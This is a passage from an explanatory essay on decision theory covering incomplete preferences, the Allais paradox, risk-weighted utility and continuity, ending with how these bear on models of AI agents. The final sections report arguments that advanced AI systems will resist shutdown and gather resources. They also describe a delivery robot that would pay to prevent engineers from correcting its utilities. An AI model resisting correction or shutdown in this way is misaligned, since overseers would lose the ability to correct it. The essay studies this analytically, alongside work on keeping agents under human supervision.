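Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a more general rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, and proves that it works. An agent that follows it compares whole plans instead of single swaps. It first discards every plan that it likes less than another available plan. It then discards any plan if it is indifferent between that plan and a discarded one, and repeats this step until there are no more to discard. Among the plans left, it avoids any that was worse than another of them from an earlier point of view, and may choose any of the rest.

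Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even if its preferences are only Suzumura consistent and chance affects what happens. For example, if an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C, it discards both B and C at the start and keeps A. The part of the rule about earlier points of view is also necessary, because Petersen shows that agents who use backward induction without it can still miss sure gains.

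### Memory and sunk costs

Thornley's policy depends on memory. When Nia has the music job and could swap it for A−, she must refuse if she gave up A to get the job, but she may accept if she had the job from the start. Gustafsson objects to this kind of reasoning. A is no longer available in either case, so he regards the fact that she once could have had it as a sunk cost, which should not affect her choice now.

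Considering sunk costs usually does harm because it keeps people from doing what they prefer, as when someone sits through a dull play because the ticket was expensive. Nia gives up nothing she prefers when she refuses A−. She has to choose somehow, and taking A into account lets her avoid a loss she cares about, so the objection is much weaker here than in the case of the play.

The principle of precaution is also less convincing for someone who knows she will follow the policy. It counts anything she could rationally choose later as a risk, even if she is certain she won't choose it. Gustafsson replies that his argument for the principle assumes nothing about what she is certain of, so a critic has to reject the assumption that past options don't matter. Rejecting it seems reasonable when an agent's preferences leave a choice open.

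An agent with no memory couldn't follow the policy, but it could keep whatever it has unless someone offers it something it prefers. Nia would then never end up with A−, though as Thornley points out, she would miss some gains. Suppose she could swap A for B and then B for A+, the vet's job with £100 more. She would refuse the first swap and stay with A. To make such gains, an agent needs at least enough memory to make a plan and carry it out, which isn't much to require of an agent that uses backward induction.

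### Do the gaps disappear?

Wentworth objects that an agent that follows the policy will gradually fill the gaps in its preferences. Once Nia has turned down A, she will always choose B over A−, as though she preferred B. Every further choice adds to the options she will not accept. Thornley agrees that her preferences could become complete in this way, but thinks it might take a very long time or never happen.

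Petersen argues that the effect is limited. If Nia knows which decisions are coming, she chooses one acceptable plan at the start, and her later choices only carry it out. Petersen compares her to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't show that it preferred the hay. If options turn up that Nia had never thought of, some of her gaps may close in practice. But suppose her preferences are transitive and all her options fall into groups, so that she can compare any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. Her choice will then always remain open between at least one option from each group.

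Wentworth replied in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that this only makes the agent fill the gaps at the start, since it acts as if its preferences were complete once it has picked a plan. Petersen answered that one choice does not reveal a preference. Nia might pick B from A, A+ and B today, and A+ from the same three tomorrow. This is correct about what Nia prefers, but it would not reassure someone who has to deal with her after she has picked her plan.

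### Do agents gain by filling their gaps?

Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them. They imagine having to share a pizza and swapping one topping for another only if both of them prefer the swap. Together they form a system with incomplete preferences.

| Utility for | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
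| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they can gain by agreeing to give up these vetoes. If one swap is offered more often than the other, they can use chance to keep the agreement fair.

Suppose John and David expect to have a mushroom pizza and be offered anchovy on 100 evenings, and to have an anchovy pizza and be offered pepperoni on another 200. If both keep their vetoes, they eat mushroom 100 times and anchovy 200 times. If instead John gives up his veto and David tosses a coin once to decide whether to give up his, on average they eat anchovy 200 times, as before, and pepperoni 100 times instead of mushroom. David's expected total utility rises from 700 to 800, and John's from 400 to 500. Wentworth and Lorell conclude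 that preferences with gaps like these are unstable, because the system can always do better by filling them in. They acknowledge that such agreements could fail if John and David had different beliefs about which offers were coming.

Thornley replies that the loss comes from the vetoes rather than the gaps. If the system can see that an offer of pepperoni will follow, it can accept anchovy as a step towards pepperoni without changing its preferences. If it can't see this, it won't know that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth answers that most real agents fall between these two cases, because they plan ahead without knowing exactly which offers they will get.

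The 300 evenings are a case of this kind. An agent that followed Petersen's rule would compare plans by both men's utilities. It would discard the plan of using both vetoes, since the agreement is better for both men, so it could gain as much as they do without first filling any gap in its preferences. But its behaviour would fit a single utility function. If we average the two men's utilities, counting David's twice as heavily as John's, mushroom is worth 4/3, and anchovy and pepperoni are each worth 7/3. Someone who maximised this average would also accept anchovy in place of mushroom, and would willingly toss a coin between anchovy and pepperoni.

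More generally, suppose an agent can randomise between plans and picks one that no other plan beats by one function without being worse by another. The plan it picks then maximises some weighted average of the functions. So Wentworth and Lorell are right that an agent that misses no gains can look like an expected-utility maximiser. But its preferences do not determine the weights, so it could have picked a plan that favoured John, and we could not have predicted its choice. The argument therefore gives an agent a reason to settle on a good plan, which it can do without having complete preferences beforehand.

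### Several utility functions instead of one

A single utility function can't represent Nia's preferences. If the two jobs had different utilities, she would prefer one of them, and if they had the same utility, an extra £100 would settle the choice. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann showed that, without completeness but with suitable versions of the other conditions, we can still find a utility function that gives a higher expected utility to whatever the agent prefers. But the function also ranks options that the agent does not, so we can't work out its preferences from the numbers. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent such preferences exactly. The agent considers one lottery at least as good as another when every function in the set agrees:

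A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B) for every utility function in the set

Suppose the delivery robot has two utility functions. Both give 1 to delivery on time and 0 to no delivery, but one gives 0.7 to late delivery and the other 0.9. As before, the ferry gives a 50% chance of delivery on time, a 40% chance of late delivery and a 10% chance of no delivery.

| | If late delivery is worth 0.7 | If late delivery is worth 0.9 |
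|---|---|---|
| Bridge, 95% open | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Bridge, 80% open | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ferry | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Long road | 0.70 | 0.90 |

When the bridge is open 95% of the time, both functions rank it above the ferry and the long road, so the robot prefers the bridge. When it is open 80% of the time, one function ranks the bridge above the long road and the other ranks it below, so the robot has a gap between the two routes. Raising the chance to 81% doesn't remove the gap. The robot with complete preferences was indifferent between these routes at exactly 85%, but this one has a gap at every chance between 70% and 90%.

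With the bridge at 80%, the robot may also take the ferry, although neither function ranks it first. A function halfway between the two gives late delivery 0.8, which makes the ferry worth 0.82 and the other two options 0.80 each. We could add this function to the set without changing the robot's preferences, because any comparison that holds under both original functions also holds under every weighted average of them.

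*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions both lists and ranges of utilities as ways to model people with incomplete preferences. Ranges alone can lose information. If we divide the pizza utilities by 4, mushroom ranges from 0.25 to 0.5 and anchovy from 0.25 to 0.75. John prefers mushroom, but from these ranges we might conclude that anchovy is at least as good.

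Gaps can also come from beliefs. The robot that arrived in a new town had credences from 0.2 to 0.9 that the bridge was open, so even with a single utility of 0.85 for late delivery, it had a gap between the two routes. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2015) describes several theories that allow for both kinds of gap by using sets of expected utilities. It adds that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it unrealistic to assume that people can always compare their options.

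If all of an agent's utility functions favour one option, that can settle her choice even when she has no preference between the possible results. Suppose an employer tosses a coin to decide which of two envelopes gets Nia's vet contract and which gets her music contract, then adds £100 a year to whichever contract is in the left envelope. If that is the vet contract, she is choosing between a better-paid vet's job and the ordinary music job. Otherwise she is choosing between a better-paid music job and the ordinary vet's job. She has a preference gap in both cases. But the left envelope gives her the same chance of each job with more money, so all her utility functions favour it. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* also defends the view that she must prefer the left envelope, even though she knows she would have no preference between the two contracts once she saw them.

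## Are independence and continuity required?

An agent with preferential gaps may need several utility functions instead of one, but each function still assigns a lottery the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This use of averages depends on independence, the axiom that adding the same possibility to two lotteries should leave their order unchanged. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate this axiom, apparently for good reasons. Continuity seems to fail for anyone who refuses to accept even the smallest risk of disaster for a small gain.

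### The Allais choices

Suppose you will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets. You can choose between gamble 1 and gamble 2, and on another occasion between gamble 3 and gamble 4.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

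Gustafsson (2020) notes in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* that Allais's own prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs. Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because they would rather be sure of a million than risk getting nothing. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, because they will probably get nothing either way and a 10% chance of five million seems better than an 11% chance of one million.

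No utility function fits both preferences. If gamble 1 has a higher expected utility than gamble 2, then

*u*($1m) > 0.10 × *u*($5m) + 0.89 × *u*($1m) + 0.01 × *u*($0)

and subtracting 0.89 × *u*($1m) from both sides gives

0.11 × *u*($1m) > 0.10 × *u*($5m) + 0.01 × *u*($0)

If gamble 4 has a higher expected utility than gamble 3, then

0.10 × *u*($5m) + 0.90 × *u*($0) > 0.11 × *u*($1m) + 0.89 × *u*($0)

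and subtracting 0.89 × *u*($0) from both sides gives

0.10 × *u*($5m) + 0.01 × *u*($0) > 0.11 × *u*($1m)

This contradicts the result for the first pair, whatever the utilities are. A curved utility for money, like Ben's, can explain either preference but not both.

Independence rules out the pattern. Tickets 12–100 give the same prize in gambles 1 and 2, and the same prize in gambles 3 and 4, so under independence they should not affect either choice. If you cover the last column of the table, the two choices are identical.

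Daniel Ellsberg described a similar pattern in choices where people don't know the probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black to win $100, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". These preferences require credences in black and in yellow that are each below 1/3, yet the two must add up to 2/3. The pattern makes sense for someone with imprecise credences who judges each bet by its lowest expected value. Red is then worth 1/3 of the prize and black nothing, while "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "red or yellow" only 1/3.

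### Regret and spread

A review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* lists three responses to the Allais paradox: we can give up expected utility theory, call the preferences irrational, or describe the choices differently so that the theory allows them.

The usual new description includes regret. If you take gamble 2 and draw ticket 1, you get nothing after turning down a certain million. With gamble 4 you would probably have got nothing anyway, so you have less to regret. If these are different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and the contradiction disappears.

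How much regret this takes depends on the other utilities. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning five million dollars has a utility of 1, and winning one million has a utility of 0.8. Gamble 4 then beats gamble 3 by 0.10 to 0.088. For gamble 1 to beat gamble 2, winning nothing and regretting it must have a utility below −1.2, so you would have to mind the regret more than missing out on five million dollars. If winning one million has a utility of 0.9 instead, winning nothing and regretting it only needs a utility below −0.1.

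Regret may well explain some people's choices, but we can remove it from the example. Suppose the prizes go to a charity and the person choosing will never learn which ticket came up. If she still chose gambles 1 and 4, she could not appeal to her own regret. We could find some other difference between the two ways of getting nothing, but if we can always do this, the axiom no longer rules anything out, as with the man and his drinks.

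Allais thought that people care about the gamble as a whole, including how widely its results are spread. The spread depends on all the possibilities together, so changing what tickets 12–100 pay changes it. This challenges the argument that makes independence seem plausible, which is that only one of the possibilities will happen, so they can't improve or spoil one another as the ingredients of a meal can. Allais proposed adding to expected utility a term that depends on a gamble's standard deviation and on how lopsided it is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022).

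The same entry compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to an even chance of two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy the second as much as the first, but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory has to describe both as valuing the second cup less than the first, which is false of the second drinker.

### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

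Buchak gives the second drinker a rule of her own. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, starts from the worst outcome of a gamble, which the agent is sure to get at least, and then adds each possible improvement. Expected utility theory multiplies each improvement by the probability of getting it. Buchak first puts that probability through a *risk function*, *r*, which represents how much the agent cares about what happens in the better cases. With the outcomes ordered from the worst, *o*₁, to the best, and *P*ᵢ for the probability of getting *o*ᵢ or something better, the risk-weighted expected utility of a lottery L is

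REU(L) = *u*(*o*₁) + *r*(*P*₂) × (*u*(*o*₂) − *u*(*o*₁)) + *r*(*P*₃) × (*u*(*o*₃) − *u*(*o*₂)) + …

The function *r* must give 0 for a probability of 0 and 1 for a probability of 1, and must never fall as the probability rises. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

Suppose the delivery robot uses *r*(*p*) = *p*², with a credence of 0.9 that the bridge is open and the same utilities as before. The worst result of taking the bridge is no delivery, worth 0, and the robot has a 0.9 chance of improving on that by 1. The bridge is therefore worth 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 instead of 0.9. The long road is still worth 0.85, because its outcome is certain, so the robot now takes the long road. It treats a 10% risk of losing the parcel as if it were 19%. A robot with *r*(*p*) = √*p* would value the bridge at about 0.95, which is more than its expected utility. *Generalizations of risk-weighted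 expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) describes the rule as weighting an outcome both by its own probability and by the probability of a strictly better one.

The squared rule also yields the Allais choices for many assignments of utility. Suppose a million has utility 0.5 and five million has utility 1. Gamble 1 then ranks above gamble 2, with a value of 0.5 against about 0.495, and gamble 4 ranks above gamble 3, with a value of 0.01 against about 0.006.

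A result by the economist Matthew Rabin gives another reason to want a rule like this. Suppose a risk-averse woman would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich she was. If she maximises expected utility, each further $110 can add at most ten elevenths as much utility as the $110 before it. Her utility for money then flattens so quickly that she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Under Buchak's rule with *r*(*p*) = *p*², she could value every dollar equally and refuse the small bet, but still accept the large one if the gain was more than $3,000.

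"Utility" no longer means quite what it meant for von Neumann and Morgenstern. The robot with the squared rule is indifferent between the routes when the bridge has about a 92% chance of being open, since 0.92² is about 0.85, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's method would give late delivery a utility of 0.92 rather than 0.85. Buchak replies with her own representation theorem, which shows how to derive an agent's credences, utilities and risk function from preferences that satisfy weaker axioms than the usual ones.

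Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg doubt that the rule handles Allais's choices as well as it seems to. It is uncertain what a million dollars will do for someone, so even gamble 1 is a gamble once we describe its outcomes fully. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) defends the rule against their objection and against worries about Dutch books.

### Planning one thing and preferring another

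The main argument for independence is that an agent that violates it can make a plan it will later prefer not to carry out. Suppose the robot's depot has a drone, which is available on half the days and always delivers on time. On the other days the robot has to drive, and in the morning it does not know whether the drone will be available. The table gives the value of each plan under the squared rule.

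| Plan if the drone is busy | Value in the morning | Value once the drone is busy |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | 0.95² = 0.9025 | 0.9² = 0.81 |
| Take the long road | 0.85 + 0.5² × 0.15 = 0.8875 | 0.85 |

In the morning the robot prefers the plan to take the bridge, which has a 95% chance of delivery on time, to the plan to take the long road, which has a 50% chance. But if the drone turns out to be busy, the robot prefers the long road. These preferences violate independence, because each plan combines its route with the same 50% chance of delivery on time. A robot that maximised expected utility would prefer the bridge both times, by 0.95 to 0.925 in the morning and by 0.9 to 0.85 later.

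Suppose that in the morning an engineer offers to lock the robot's steering so that it will take the bridge if the drone is busy. The lock uses battery power, which lowers the robot's utility by 0.01 whatever happens.

```
Morning
├── pay 0.01 for the lock: worth 0.8925
│   ├── drone available (1/2): on time
│   └── drone busy (1/2): bridge
│       ├── open (0.9): on time
│       └── closed (0.1): no delivery
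└── refuse: worth 0.8875
    ├── drone available (1/2): on time
    └── drone busy (1/2): choose a route
        ├── bridge: worth 0.81
        └── long road: worth 0.85 (robot's choice)
```

The robot can predict that it will take the long road if it refuses the lock, so it pays for the lock. But it could have had the same chances for free by refusing the lock and taking the bridge. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses a decision tree with this structure to argue against violating independence.

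A robot without foresight would do worse. Suppose it starts with a booking for the long road and can change the booking at any time for 0.01. In the morning, it pays 0.01 to switch to the bridge. If the drone is busy, the robot pays another 0.01 to switch back. If the drone is available, the robot has paid once for a booking it doesn't use.

The robot would also turn down free information. If it must choose a route before it hears about the drone, it chooses the bridge, and its prospects are worth 0.9025. If it hears first, it will choose the long road whenever the drone is busy, and its prospects are worth 0.8875. Buchak pointed out this exception to Good's theorem.

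Gustafsson has another argument aimed directly at the Allais choices, which generalises one that Howard Raiffa published in 1968. Suppose a coin decides whether a woman chooses between gambles 1 and 2 or between gambles 3 and 4. She has to pay a dollar for gamble 1, and likewise for gamble 4, but gambles 2 and 3 are free. If she has the usual preferences, and they are strong enough to survive a dollar's difference, she will pay however the coin lands. Before the toss, her chances are as follows:

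| | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 on heads, gamble 4 on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Gamble 2 on heads, gamble 3 on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |

She pays a dollar for chances she could have had for free. An aversion to risk can't justify this, because the free plan is no riskier. Gustafsson points out that Buchak herself accepts a principle that implies the free plan is better.

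### Should past risks count?

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond proved that an agent that does not maximise expected utility must, in some series of choices, either fail to follow its own plans or base a choice on more than what can still happen. Many defenders of Allais's pattern accept the second alternative.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argues that a risk can still matter after it fails to occur, because the agent has borne it. On this view, when the drone is busy, the robot should still treat the two routes as parts of the gambles it considered in the morning. It compares 0.9025 with 0.8875 again and takes the bridge as planned, so it has no reason to pay for the lock.

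A well-known example makes this more plausible. A mother has one sweet and two children, and would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. Her daughter wins the toss. If the mother considered only what could still happen, she would want to toss again, so she would never hand over the sweet. It is more sensible to say that her son has already had his chance. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, connect preferences for fairness like hers with the debate about risk.

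McClennen's resolute agent would also take the bridge, but only because it planned to. It need not think that the drone matters once the drone is busy. A resolute robot is in a better position than the resolute professor, whose cyclical preferences made each plan worse than some other. The robot has complete and transitive preferences among plans, and it sticks to its favourite.

Both replies make planning harder. Dynamic programming, a standard method for long decision problems, relies on backward induction and ignores how the agent reached each situation. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) points out that this method does not work if agents follow Machina's or McClennen's advice. The robot would have to remember the chance of a drone, so an engineer could not work out the best route from the fork once and reuse it every day.

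Gustafsson answers with his earlier assumption that only the options still open matter. Suppose another robot with the same credences, utilities and risk function reaches the same fork, but its depot has never had a drone. The two robots face the same options, yet on Machina's view one should take the bridge and the other the long road.

*Money-Pump Arguments* also examines how a resolute agent keeps to its plan. If the robot still prefers the long road at the fork, it acts against its own preference. If making the plan changed its preferences, it avoided the loss only by giving up the preferences the argument was meant to criticise. If making the plan left it unable to take the long road, the plan works like the engineer's lock, which was a separate option with a price. The robot might instead value keeping to plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson thinks this is irrational once the reasons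 for the plan no longer apply.

The last step is open to doubt because, as Gustafsson admits, it restricts what an agent may rationally care about. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that the sequential argument fails however we understand an agent's attitude to gambles. If the agent cares about the shape of a gamble for its own sake, we can't show that its choices serve its ends badly. If it cares about gambles only for their possible outcomes, it can avoid choices that serve its ends badly without giving up its preferences.

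So the sequential argument is good against an agent that cares only about what lies ahead, because such an agent will sometimes pay money and get nothing in return if it violates independence. The argument is much weaker against an agent that also cares about the risks it has already taken, as long as it remembers them and acts accordingly. That agent loses nothing by its own standards, though we may find its concern with the past strange.

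### A penny, a dollar and death

Most people prefer a dollar to a penny, and a penny to dying. Continuity implies that some gamble between the dollar and death is exactly as good as the penny. Independence then implies that any such gamble with a smaller risk of death is better than the penny. Many people would say that no risk of death is worth 99 cents. But someone who crosses a busy road to save a dollar on milk seems to accept such a risk, so people may satisfy continuity more often than they think.

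A person who really would not accept any such risk has *lexical* priorities. She ranks options the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. She compares chances of survival first and considers money only if those chances are exactly equal.

Ordered lists of numbers can represent her preferences, though no single utility function can. Suppose the robot cares first about delivering the parcel at all, and only then about delivering it on time. No delivery is (0, 0), late delivery is (1, 0) and delivery on time is (1, 1). To compare two lotteries, we take the expected value of each place in the list, then compare these values from left to right.

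| Route | Chance of delivery | Chance of delivery on time |
|---|---|---|
| Long road | 1 | 0 |
| Bridge, 90% open | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bridge, 99.9999% open | 0.999999 | 0.999999 |
| Tunnel, always open, on time half the days | 1 | 0.5 |

The robot ranks the tunnel first and the long road second, ahead of both bridges. If we gave late delivery a single utility, say 0.99999, the robot would have to prefer any bridge whose chance of being open was higher than that. The robot's actual preferences still satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) credits Hausner and Wendel with working out in 1952 exactly how the expected utility theorem changes without continuity.

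With these preferences, the robot would almost always ignore the customer's time, because real routes almost never carry exactly the same risk. It would take a week-long detour to lower the risk of losing the parcel by one in a billion. A designer who wanted the robot to be very careful, but less extreme than this, could give late delivery a utility of 0.9999. The robot would then accept a risk of losing the parcel of up to one in ten thousand to be on time.

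Gustafsson tries to use the same feature to defend continuity. Suppose the person with lexical priorities has a ticket that pays a dollar but carries a one-in-a-trillion risk of death. She will swap it for a penny, giving up 99 cents. She would give up the same 99 cents if the risk were a thousand or a million times smaller. An exploiter can therefore take a fixed sum from her and be almost certain that she would have survived if she had kept the ticket.

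Gustafsson calls this only "almost a money-pump argument", because she gets a slightly better chance of living for her 99 cents. He concedes that paying for almost nothing may be less clearly irrational than paying for nothing, but he still finds the argument compelling. He gives a mirror-image argument about someone who thinks one outcome is infinitely better than the rest, as in Pascal's argument that any chance of eternal life is worth a wager. Such a person would pay any finite sum for the slightest increase in the chance of that outcome, which Gustafsson calls fanatical. Neither person faces a sure loss, so these arguments show that lexical preferences are extreme, not that they are self-defeating.

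### Infinitely many outcomes

Continuity causes a different problem if an agent has to rank lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. If utilities have no upper limit, we can build a St Petersburg game with prizes in utility instead of money, and its expected utility is infinite. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of playing has infinite expected utility, so no gamble between the game and losing the parcel is exactly as good as delivery on time, and continuity fails. If we add a little to every prize, the new game is better however the coin lands, but its expected utility is no higher. These problems disappear if utility is bounded, meaning that it has an upper and a lower limit. Hara and colleagues' version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which covers all lotteries, including infinite ones, yields a bounded utility function, and the philosopher Vann McGee has argued that a rational agent's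 utilities should be bounded. But bounded utilities make an agent very cautious once it is doing well. If the worst outcome is worth 0 and no outcome can be worth more than 1, an agent that is sure of 0.99 must refuse any gamble with a 2% chance of the worst outcome, however good the other prize is.

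## The theorem's assumptions in models of AI agents

Even if rationality does not require all of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, advanced AI systems might satisfy them anyway. If violating an axiom costs a system something, its designers have a reason to remove the violation. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro put forward an argument of this kind in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, developed it. It goes roughly as follows:

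1. An agent that we cannot represent as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. This is a strategy that is worse than another available one in some respect the agent cares about, and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So we can represent sufficiently advanced AI systems as maximising expected utility.

The professor who paid $60 to end up with her original contract followed a dominated strategy, since she could have kept both the contract and the money by refusing every swap. Writers who accept the conclusion often add that such systems will gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal.

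### Do any theorems support the first premise?

Supporters of the argument often cite "coherence theorems" as proof of the first premise, but Elliott Thornley objects that none of these theorems states it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, like Savage's, links a set of axioms to a formula and is not about losses. The Dutch book theorems are about losses but restrict only an agent's credences, so a man with coherent credences can still prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. Money-pump arguments connect preferences to losses, but they need assumptions that no theorem supplies, such as that the options an agent has turned down should not affect its later choices. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they may not work against an agent with preferential gaps.

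The complete class theorem comes closest to the premise. The statistician Abraham Wald proved the first version in the 1940s. The theorem concerns policies that specify what to do after each possible observation. Suppose the delivery robot has the camera that gives the right reading 90% of the time. The robot has four policies to choose from, not counting random ones, and the table gives the average utility of each.

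| Policy | If the bridge is open | If the bridge is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the bridge | 1 | 0 |
| Always take the long road | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Take the bridge only if the camera reads "open" | 0.985 | 0.765 |
| Take the bridge only if the camera reads "closed" | 0.865 | 0.085 |

The last policy, doing the opposite of what the camera suggests, is dominated because the third does better whether the bridge is open or closed, so no credence makes it best. None of the others is dominated. The long road has the highest expected utility if the credence that the bridge is open is below about 0.39, the bridge does if it is above about 0.98, and trusting the camera does in between.

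According to the theorem, a policy is in general undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that are above zero for every possible circumstance. To see why, we can plot each policy as a point, with its average for an open bridge on one axis and for a closed bridge on the other. If we include policies that choose between these four at random, the points fill a shape with no dents. An undominated policy lies on the upper right edge, where we can lay a ruler against the shape without cutting into it. The slope of the ruler gives a credence for which that policy is best.

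So this theorem does connect expected utility with avoiding domination. But the numbers in the table come from the robot's utilities, and, as Thornley points out, the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. If the robot had two utility functions, most of the cells would need two numbers and the theorem would not apply as it stands.

Some of Thornley's critics reply that if there is a good money-pump argument for each axiom, it hardly matters whether we call the combined result a theorem. They are right about the label, but the disagreement about completeness doesn't depend on it. An agent with preferential gaps can avoid every sure loss if it follows a rule like Petersen's, so defending the first premise requires some further reason to think that advanced systems will have no gaps.

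### Will AI systems avoid exploitation?

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, doubts both premises and doubts that the conclusion would tell us much. His objection to the first premise is about continuity rather than completeness. Since he wants only to model how systems behave, he suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds. But Gustafsson's argument for continuity, the closest anyone has come to a money pump for it, involves no sure loss.

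An AI system might have an understandable reason to violate continuity. Bales imagines one that cares about suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer, and so would accept some finite loss to avoid any chance that infinitely many people suffer. Such a system would not necessarily be easy to cheat, because if a stranger promised it infinite value for £100, it would have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere.

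The case for the second premise is that people will work extremely hard to make AI systems competent, and being exploitable is a form of incompetence. Bales replies that some institutions under great pressure to perform are exploitable. Many company boards decide by majority vote. If two of three directors prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z and two prefer Z to X, the board has cyclical preferences, even if each director's preferences are transitive. Companies still use majority voting, presumably because cycles seldom do them much harm or because voting has other advantages.

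Immunity to money pumps may also be of little use. To exploit a system's cyclical preferences, someone has to know about them, want to exploit them, and have the right things to trade. Most exploitation in real life depends on lies, threats or better information. A thief who wants the robot's parcel will claim to be the customer, and the robot could believe him even if it satisfied every axiom.

Satisfying the axioms also has drawbacks. It takes effort that could instead go into teaching a system to recognise thieves. Bales also describes a system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. To give the successor transitive preferences, the system must drop or reverse one of its own, so the successor might pay to get A instead of C. Because the system prefers C to A, it would see the successor as paying for a worse outcome.

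These replies are more convincing for some systems than for others. A program that makes millions of trades a day with strangers gives them many chances to find a cycle in its preferences, whereas a robot that only carries parcels gives very few. An agent can also lose without an exploiter if ordinary events present the choices in the wrong order. Such losses give designers a reason to remove the inconsistencies that are likely to cause them, but not every inconsistency.

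The conclusion is not very informative by itself, because any behaviour fits some utility function over histories. Bales still thinks a weaker argument holds, which is that pressure to avoid exploitation will push AI systems towards behaving like expected-utility maximisers, particularly in situations that they often face and that carry a real risk of exploitation. He suggests using expected utility alongside other models, such as game theory and informal accounts of goals.

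### Other assumptions of the model

The axioms describe an agent's preferences at one time. If we use them to model a system over months or years, we usually assume its preferences stay the same. Suppose engineers want to raise the robot's utility for late delivery from 0.85 to 0.95, because customers have complained about lost parcels. On a day when the bridge has a 0.9 chance of being open, the altered robot will take the long road. The robot's present utilities give that choice 0.85 instead of 0.9, so it should be willing to give up to 0.05 for each such day to prevent the change. Omohundro argued that expected-utility maximisers would generally protect their utility functions for this reason.

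One alternative is to make the robot uncertain about what it should want. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study "assistance games", in which a robot's only aim is to satisfy a person's preferences, which it must learn from what she does. This robot would treat the complaints as evidence that late delivery had been worth 0.95 all along, and it would accept the correction. They prove that if the person reasons imperfectly, the robot will stay under human supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about her utilities. A robot that was sure it knew better would have less reason to defer. The model still assumes the person's preferences are fixed. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed that someone whose preferences change should choose by a weighted average of her past, present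 and future utilities, but this leaves open what the weights should be.

A lottery lists every outcome that could result, but real agents meet outcomes they have never thought of. If a parcel arrives on time but crushed, none of the delivery robot's three utilities applies. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule that an agent that discovers a new possibility should take some credence away from the old ones but keep the ratios between them the same. If the robot learns that the bridge may be open only to pedestrians, and gives this a credence of 0.1, its credences for an open and a closed bridge fall from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.81 and 0.09. The rule doesn't specify what credence or utility a new possibility should have.

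The model also ignores the time and computing power that calculation takes. If the robot has 20 parcels to deliver, it can put the stops in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 77 years. There are much faster methods for 20 stops, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every problem of this kind. Bales notes that the difficulty remains even if a system only needs to behave *as if* it maximised expected utility, since it would still have to find the right answers. It could approximate them, or describe the world more coarsely.

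In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined an alternative called *bounded optimality*. An agent is bounded optimal if its program does at least as well on average as any other program would on the same machine. A bounded-optimal delivery robot might use a rough rule that sometimes picks the second-best order of stops, because computing the best order would take so long that every delivery would be late. Its choices could violate the axioms, but this would not be a fault in the program, because any program that removed the violations would do worse on the same machine. However, the designer has to find the best program, which may be even harder than finding the best action.

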